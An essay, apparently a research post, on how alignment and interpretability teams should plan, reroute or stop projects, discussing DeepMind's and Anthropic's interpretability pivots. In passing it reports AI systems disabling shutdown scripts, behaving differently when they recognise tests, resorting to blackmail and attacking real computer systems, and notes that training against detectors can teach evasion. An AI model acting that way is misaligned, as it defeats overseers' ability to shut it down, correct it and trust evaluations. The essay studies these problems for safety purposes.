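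These results fit together fairly well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two Princeton case studies, notes that the evaluations in which agents make progress mostly involve narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Alignment research includes some steps that are easy to verify, such as reducing flattery on several good benchmarks, and others that are not, such as deciding whether an SAE has found a model's true concepts.

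Within a single step, the work that AI speeds up least limits the time saved. Suppose four of the six months go on coding and experiments and two on deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and experiments five times faster, the step takes 2.8 months, and the assumption that AI halves step times looks reasonable. If people also need an extra month to check the AI's work, the step takes 3.8 months. Twelve steps then fit before the deadline instead of sixteen, and the chance of finishing at r = 0.8 is 32% instead of 46%.

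### Finding the next missing step

AI assistance could speed up the discovery of new steps by solving the current ones sooner. If the SAE features of 2023 had been available in 2021, researchers could have found absorption two years earlier. The table already includes this effect because it assumes that r stays the same while the steps get shorter, so researchers run into the same problems in half the time.

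That assumption is doubtful, because somebody also has to notice that a solution has failed. With Anthropic's training against blackmail, noticing the failure took a separate audit. An agent whose task is to raise a score has no particular reason to check whether the score still measures what it was meant to. The Princeton system had a related weakness. Huxiu says it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to backtrack when its methods stopped working, and reviewed its own work too leniently.

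Automated researchers may also explore less widely than you would expect from how many there are. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for flattery, 98% used the same published technique. When the team accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the agents still matched or beat their earlier benchmark scores. On separate audits, the novel method did much better for power-seeking and worse for flattery. Agents can apparently explore more widely when told to, but none of these studies measured how quickly agents discover that a plan lacks a step.

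If a team using AI marks steps as solved too soon, the remaining problems will come back later as new steps, and r will rise. In the table, the chance of finishing is 46% both with eight steps at r = 0.5 and with sixteen steps at r = 0.8. An increase in r from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore cancel the benefit of working twice as fast.

Until a team has its own records, it should assume that AI speeds up only the steps with a trustworthy test of success. Suppose two of the five original steps have such a test and AI halves their length, while the other three still take six months each. The original plan then takes 24 months, which leaves 24 for new steps. New problems usually lack good benchmarks, so each new step should get six months, and four will fit. The total is nine steps, one more than without AI. This raises the chance of finishing from 46% to 57% at r = 0.5, and from 14% to 18% at r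 = 0.8.

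## When to narrow, reroute or stop

A team that keeps finding new steps can carry on, accept a weaker goal, look for another route to the same goal, or stop. The choice depends on both how many new steps there are and where they come from.

It makes sense to continue a plan while solving a step reveals, on average, fewer than one new step and the remaining steps fit in the time left. Narrowing the goal makes sense when partial results are already useful and only the full goal requires the missing steps. For instance, tracing one behaviour takes fewer steps than guaranteeing that a model will never do something.

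If the new problems belong to the method, the team should look for another route. Absorption, for example, is a problem with SAEs, so a team can avoid it by not using them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a small example from security. Anthropic had set out to build "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that people can attribute them to specific weights. In October it changed the name to "inference verification" because the old name suggested only one of several ways to get high assurance that nobody had tampered with the outputs.

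A team should stop if every route it knows depends on a step nobody knows how to take, or if its members could clearly achieve more elsewhere. MIRI gave up its non-public research partly because progress was slow.

### DeepMind's change of goal

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team now works. A project starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. The researchers then look for a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models to track progress toward the North Star.

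One North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them. The proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A very simple method worked there. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

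The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. They also want evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. A vector that changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is stronger evidence than an SAE feature that seems to represent test recognition.

The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and linear probes. It did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script during a test in which it was solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even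 with this instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in other models.

Open-ended exploration gets a time limit, usually two weeks, though the team accepts that slow experiments need longer. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they can extend the work once, for another fixed period, and should then move on. The team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

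These rules came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he learned little in the first half of the year. The researchers were improving a reconstruction score without knowing what score they needed. They learned more once they asked what SAEs could do. SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept, but they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

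### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term agenda to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

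Lindsey gives urgent safety needs as a reason. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that reading models' written reasoning will catch fewer problems, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also need to investigate incidents such as models' attacks on real computer systems by finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

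Anthropic also has newer tools that don't require a complete list of features. For one of these, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its internal states into text.

The table separates the two teams' reasons by type.

| Reason | Team | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs' reconstruction error shows no sign of going away | DeepMind | Unforeseen step |
| Features spread across layers | DeepMind | Possible unforeseen step |
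| Networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments misleading | DeepMind | Possible unforeseen step |
| Models now use tools and reason at length | DeepMind | Change in the models |
| Current models behave in ways that make good proxy tasks | DeepMind | Better alternative |
| Written reasoning may become less informative | Anthropic | Urgent safety need |
| Incidents need investigation | Anthropic | Urgent safety need |
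| Developers need to predict how training will shape alignment | Anthropic | Urgent safety need |

Only the first three rows are evidence that the original plan was incomplete. The DeepMind team gives more weight to the promise of its new approach than to any of the obstacles, and it can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment. The two decisions therefore don't prove that the original goal was out of reach.

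### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal view defending the original goal. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers can suddenly see that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a mechanistic account could distinguish a scheming model from an honest one when both behave the same way.

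Gao's second argument is that knowing why an alignment method works stays useful for longer. AGI will probably look very different from current models, and developers who have this knowledge have a better idea of which changes would break the method. Those who know only that it works may get no warning.

DeepMind's team worries that ambitious research lacks feedback, but Gao thinks it has good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the model performs worse. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to measure progress, and suggests starting with weaker tests and working up.

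The circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, a well-known study explained how a small language model completes a sentence with the right name. Its circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair because they trained new models to be interpretable, but Gao expects the method to extend to existing models. The next target would be a fully interpretable model like GPT-1, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

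A commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods may be limited. They produce a warning signal, but training against that signal teaches the model to evade detection. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach also favors the wrong research. Interpretability work requires the extra work of looking inside the model, yet it has to compete with methods that skip that step, so the projects that survive are those that beat a baseline, whether or not they explain anything.

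In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that planning around impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries. Ngo doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

The neuron findings of 2026 strengthen the case for full understanding. Ten months after DeepMind's announcement and shortly before Anthropic's, Cammarata published the claim that most neurons are readable. One of DeepMind's reasons was the limited progress of dictionary learning. If neurons are readable without dictionary learning, its limited progress was a reason to change the method and keep the goal. Cammarata reached this conclusion after many months of studying neurons and circuits, which is hard to fit into a two-week limit.

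These results don't show that DeepMind's team should have stayed. Researchers who work with neurons still have to explain attention and many weak activations. testingthewaters also points out that outsiders don't know whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished model designs. Readable neurons would also help with practical tasks.

The most serious reply to Gao argued that fully understanding a model is impossible in principle. To answer every question about a model with certainty, a person would have to take in all of its detail, because hidden structure anywhere could invalidate the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, it is no longer clear what makes the research ambitious. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, because it seems likely to produce new tools and apply to future models.

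DeepMind's team also describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, so the disagreement is mostly about how many people should work on it. A funder with many teams should keep some of them on it, since a breakthrough would help everyone, but a single team that has to deliver a working monitor in 18 months shouldn't rely on that breakthrough happening.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei announced an Anthropic goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He made a separate bet that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would become a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems.

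The evidence at the time was encouraging but limited. In one exercise, a team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were perhaps 3% of the total.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic hasn't shown that it has met the target. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, less than four weeks remain. Anthropic now uses interpretability regularly in its alignment assessments, but regular use doesn't show how many problems it catches.

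The wording also makes the target hard to score, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Planting known flaws would solve this. If investigators using interpretability found 15 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 91%, assuming independent flaws. That would barely support "most", at least for flaws like the planted ones. Anthropic has run some such tests, though less extensively than it had planned.

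Anthropic's new priorities may make the 2027 target easier to reach, because detecting problems doesn't require fully understanding the model. The change is a greater risk to the longer-term bet, since the team now spends less of its effort on understanding models completely.

### A review and stopping procedure

A team can make these decisions less dependent on hindsight by agreeing on five rules:

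1. Attempt a crude version of the whole route early, for example in the first three months of a 30-month plan.
2. Before starting a step, write down the result that would show another step is missing.
3. Log every added, removed or reworded step with its date and cause.
4. Re-estimate r, the new-step ratio, at fixed intervals, such as every six months.
5. Before work begins, set a condition for narrowing, rerouting or stopping, and name the person who will apply it.

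A crude attempt at a practical task would probably have helped the SAE researchers. In May 2023, Olah acknowledged that Anthropic's longer-term path was unclear because it had focused on foundations such as superposition. Once SAEs worked on a small model, a quick trial could have revealed the information loss that DeepMind found in tests in 2025.

Anthropic's prototype for extreme security is a better-documented success. In May 2026, after initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It built a small prototype anyway, and by October it planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

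A crude attempt can mislead by succeeding. In 2018, debate helped a classifier recognise handwritten digits, but the debaters only revealed a few pixels, so the dishonest one had no long argument in which to hide a flaw. A crude attempt can also fail only because the tools are poor. Language-model neurons looked unreadable in 2022, but better tools later made many of them readable. The team should therefore record which tools it used and repeat a failed attempt when those tools improve.

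DeepMind's SAE tests illustrate the second rule. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would do better on unfamiliar data, so when they did worse, the problem was obvious. But the rule fails if the measurement is invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a plan with the rule "more than 2% misaligned behaviour means the training is incomplete", but it scored 0% partly because it recognised the tests.

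DeepMind's team recommends checking whether a proxy task still tracks the real goal, but doesn't specify when or how to check, or who should do it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* identifies this as the central gap in the team's approach. A plan should name an outside checker and a date, and should also treat a surprisingly good result as a reason to check.

The log matters because different causes require different responses. Without a stated cause, the postponement of Anthropic's security inventory could look like an unforeseen step. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic promises to try not to make goals less ambitious because "we simply can't execute".

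When a company changes a goal, readers have to take its word for why. When Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which it had only partly met, it said it wanted to reflect on which goals were most effective. That could mean the goal was badly chosen or the rest of it was too hard. Someone outside the team should therefore judge the cause of each change.

Regular estimates of r can be too low soon after a success. In January 2024, three months after the first convincing SAE features, r was 0 because the solved step hadn't yet revealed any of the problems later counted as new steps. By the end of the year it had revealed two, absorption and the error that larger SAEs don't remove, so r was 2. A confidence interval partly shows this risk, since one solved step and no new ones are compatible with any r up to about 3.7 at 95% confidence. The team should also report a second estimate that leaves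 out steps solved in the past year.

The earlier example of a plan with five six-month steps and a 48-month deadline also illustrates the stopping condition. After 24 months, the team has solved four steps and has time for four more. Its chance of finishing depends on how many new steps have appeared.

| New steps by month 24 | Open steps | Chance if r = 0.5 | Chance if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
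| 0 | 1 | 92% | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 43% | 19% |
| 3 | 4 | 14% | 4% |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the team agrees to change course if three or more new steps have appeared. At r = 0.5, this would affect about 323 of every 1,000 such plans, and only about 24 of those would otherwise have finished on time. At r = 0.8, a limit of two new steps might be better.

A simple time limit is riskier. If Olah and colleagues had given themselves two years from March 2020 to find a working method for polysemantic neurons, they would have stopped 19 months before SAEs produced convincing features. Whether that would have been a mistake depends partly on whether the field needed SAEs.

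Short time limits can also end good exploratory work. Researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. This finding suggested concrete tests, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have made no progress if the researchers had started with a proxy task. The team thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has good judgement and early access to new models.

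When a team sets a stopping condition, it should allow for signs of progress and state what it will do if it stops. If the plan is to guarantee that a model never deceives its users, the team could write: "If three or more new steps have appeared by month 24, and no other route has fewer open steps, we will drop the guarantee and deliver a detector for known kinds of deception."
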